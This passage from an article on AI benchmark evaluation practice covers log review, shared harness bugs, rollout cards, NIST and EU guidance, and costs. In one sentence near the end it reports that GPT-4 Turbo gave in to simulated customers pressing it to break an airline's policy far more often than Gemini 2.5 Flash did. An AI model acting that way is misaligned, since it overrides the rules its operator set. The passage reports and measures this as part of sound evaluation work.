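To validate the models' labels, Kirgis and colleagues compared them with their own:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Share of the flagged tasks that the team also judged faulty | Share of the team's 25 faulty tasks that the reviewer flagged |
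|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The models missed few of the faulty tasks but raised many apparent false alarms. They therefore worked well as a first filter, with people making the final decisions.

These percentages depend on the team's own labels, which agreed only moderately well with those of Amazon's team (kappa = 0.64). Amazon's team had flagged four tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged all four too, so Amazon's team agreed with four of its nine apparent false alarms. Amazon's team flagged only one of the three tasks with off-course customers, and each model missed one of the three.

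Two details weaken the validation further. Kirgis and colleagues advise testing a rubric on logs not used to develop it, but these figures cover all 50 tasks, including those used to develop the rubric. According to the paper, the models also did not see whether a run had passed, but the first step of its printed rubric is to check this. It is therefore unclear how independently the models judged the grader's decisions.

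The network, like Kirgis and colleagues, concentrates on failed runs and odd outputs. This saves time, but also reading a random sample of passing runs would help find undeserved successes.

Even careful reviewers can miss errors if the log is incomplete. An agent's instructions may come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider, so one file may not show everything the agent received. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that the log also include the grader's input, rubric and decision. Without these, a reviewer may blame the agent for a grading mistake.

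### A second team and a shared harness

A second team that reruns the first team's code learns whether the code and settings are complete and how much the score varies by chance, but it repeats any mistake in the code. If the second team instead writes its own code from the written procedure, a coding mistake is likely to make the results disagree, as happened with Singapore's answer extraction in the three-institute trial.

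The teams should compare individual items as well as totals. If one team's parser rejects ten correct answers and the other team's time limit cuts off ten different ones, both teams report the same score, and only the item-by-item comparison reveals the two faults. This comparison can't reveal a fault that both teams share, such as a wrong reference answer. Two teams are also too few to measure how much operators vary in general, which takes a crossed design with many more operators.

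The network recommends established software such as Inspect or Moonshot, which reduces the risk of mistakes in home-made code and makes it easier for others to repeat a test. However, many teams use the same harness, so a bug in it can affect all of them without their realising it.

Suppose ten laboratories each write their own code, and each has a 10% chance of making a serious scoring mistake. On average, one laboratory will be wrong, and its result will probably stand out. If all ten instead share a harness with a 10% chance of a bug, the average number of wrong laboratories is still one, but there is a 90% chance that none are wrong and a 10% chance that all ten are. In the second case, comparing their results would not reveal the bug. A shared harness that many people have tested may have a much lower chance of a bug, say 2%, which would mean fewer wrong results on average, but they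 would still be harder to notice.

Zhao and colleagues show that scoring bugs in shared harnesses are a real problem. They used language models to classify 16,560 problem reports, after checking the models' labels against people's. Scoring errors made up 8.3% of the reports, or about 1,400, while missing features (24.3%) and poor documentation (20.3%) were far more common. These figures don't measure how much damage each problem did, and they leave out bugs that nobody noticed. The study also doesn't show whether home-made code would have been better, because it covers only widely used harnesses.

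Some of the worst cases arose when somebody used a harness in a way its developers had not expected. In lm-evaluation-harness, the code for the social-bias test BBQ relied on answers meaning "unknown" always being in certain positions in a list. When a user ran it on a version of the data with different answers, the code misclassified over 8,000 of them without a warning. Operators who share a harness can still get different results. The same harness gave Llama-2-7B 61.5% on the trivia test TriviaQA with one program for running the model and 7.0% with another.

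A shared harness is still the better choice for most work. It removes many accidental differences, and its many users are more likely to notice bugs, as they did with the summaries and the image scores. But agreement between teams that use it should not count as independent confirmation. Zhao and colleagues recommend running independently written versions of a scoring method on the same outputs before releasing it. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole test, because the model doesn't have to answer again.

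### What another team needs to repeat a run

The network tells evaluators to keep the full logs and to record the settings that produced them. Its main requirements correspond closely to the errors that a second team would need to rule out:

| What to record | What another team can check with it |
|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Whether both teams tested the same model under similar conditions |
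| Exact version of the evaluation code | Whether a later change to the code explains a difference |
| Prompt templates, temperature and reasoning effort | Whether the model received the same request |
| Whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to bypass them | Whether refusals lowered the score |
| Scoring settings, the number of attempts and how they were combined | Whether both teams counted success in the same way |
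| Logs of the model and of any model that graded it | Where two runs diverged |
| The purpose of each run | Whether a debugging run got into the final score |

A record of the requested settings isn't always enough, because software may ignore them. Zhao and colleagues describe such a fault in COMET, a program that scores translations. COMET accepted a setting called "sparsemax", but two of its model types used the default, "softmax", instead. An operator who recorded the requested setting correctly could still have misreported how the program worked. Logs should therefore show what the software did as well as what the operator requested.

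Even a complete list of settings can't help a team rerun a test after a provider has withdrawn the model. Masters and colleagues propose publishing "rollout cards", which preserve the runs themselves. A card has three main parts:

- The rollout record contains the task, the state of the environment, the agent's actions, the tools' replies, files, timings and failures.
- The reporting rules state which parts of the record each score uses and how the software calculates it.
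- The drops manifest lists what each score leaves out, including any runs that the operator excluded.

A score for finished tasks may ignore how long each action took. The manifest lists this omission, and anyone who wants to study speed can go back to the timings in the record. If privacy or licensing prevents the operator from publishing some of the material, the card lists what is missing and why.

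Masters and colleagues tested the idea on four sets of partly published records and found results that the original reports did not contain. In one set, from a system that proves mathematical theorems, they found that longer searches were associated with less success, and they did not have to run a model again to learn this. The examples show that old logs can be valuable, but because Masters and colleagues chose them, we can't tell from them how often a published log will be worth the effort of preparing it.

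Current practice falls far short of both standards. The gaps that *Evaluation Cards* found in results on MMLU-Pro are typical, since 96.5% of the results in its whole database lacked at least one basic setting. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported results, the outside testers had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Some developers may have disclosed settings in documents that the database doesn't cover, but a reader would have to find those documents.

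### What official documents require

Much of the network's advice builds on AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary. NIST released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The network's July document still linked to that draft, so anyone wanting to cite AI 800-2 as a finished standard would first need to check for a newer version.

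A newer version may have a different number. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published in November 2026, announced a draft on a related subject as SP 2400-801. The NIST centre responsible for both drafts has also changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. According to the network, Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the score reflects the ability under test, and external validity means the result carries over to real conditions. A parser that rejects correct answers reduces internal validity. A test with unrealistically small budgets may correctly measure performance under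 those budgets but lack external validity.

The Code is voluntary, so Appendix 3 commits only the companies that sign it. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers can follow the Code to show that they comply, and those that don't must show it in another adequate way. These duties fall on providers, not on an outside laboratory that tests a model on its own initiative.

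When a company reruns its own test, it shows only what metrologists call repeatability. To show what they call reproducibility, it needs results from another operator or set-up, which it can hardly get without disclosing how it ran the test.

### What the checks cost

Log review and repeat runs cost money that an operator could spend on more tasks or more attempts. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a log is much cheaper than producing it, because an agent rereads its growing history at every step. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. It reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and so on up to 60,000 at the last, for a total of 930,000. A reviewing model reads the finished log of 60,000 tokens once. Even if it reads the log five times while the team improves its rubric, it reads 300,000 tokens, less than a third of what the agent read.

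The real saving is probably smaller, because providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, and the calculation leaves out the cost of having people check the labels. Kirgis and colleagues give no measured costs for either. But their review did limit the manual work, because people could judge 50 tasks instead of reading more than 3,000 runs.

More runs would have measured the original score more precisely, but they would not have revealed that half the tasks were faulty. The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks where the customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy, although the two models had similar scores.

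A harder objection is that reviewers also rely on their own judgement. One team's decision to exclude a task can raise a score, and another careful team may disagree with it, as Amazon's did on nine tasks. More reviewers could check the first ones, but they would need checking too. Kirgis and colleagues accept that log analysis is imperfect but argue that it still provides information that scores can't. That reply is fair if the operator publishes the original and corrected scores with her decision on each task, so that readers who disagree with some decisions can work out how much those decisions affect the score. Kirgis and colleagues published their labels for all 50 tasks next to those of Amazon's team and the two models.

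The network says it is still an open question which practices an evaluator with little money should put first. It seems sensible to start with the cheapest checks. Running an agent that does nothing and replaying the reference solutions require no calls to the tested model, and the operator can usually get error counts from logs she already has. Reading a random sample of passes and failures takes longer, but it can reveal faults she did not think to test for. A fully independent repetition costs the most, so it makes most sense when a single result will decide something important, such as whether a company releases a model.
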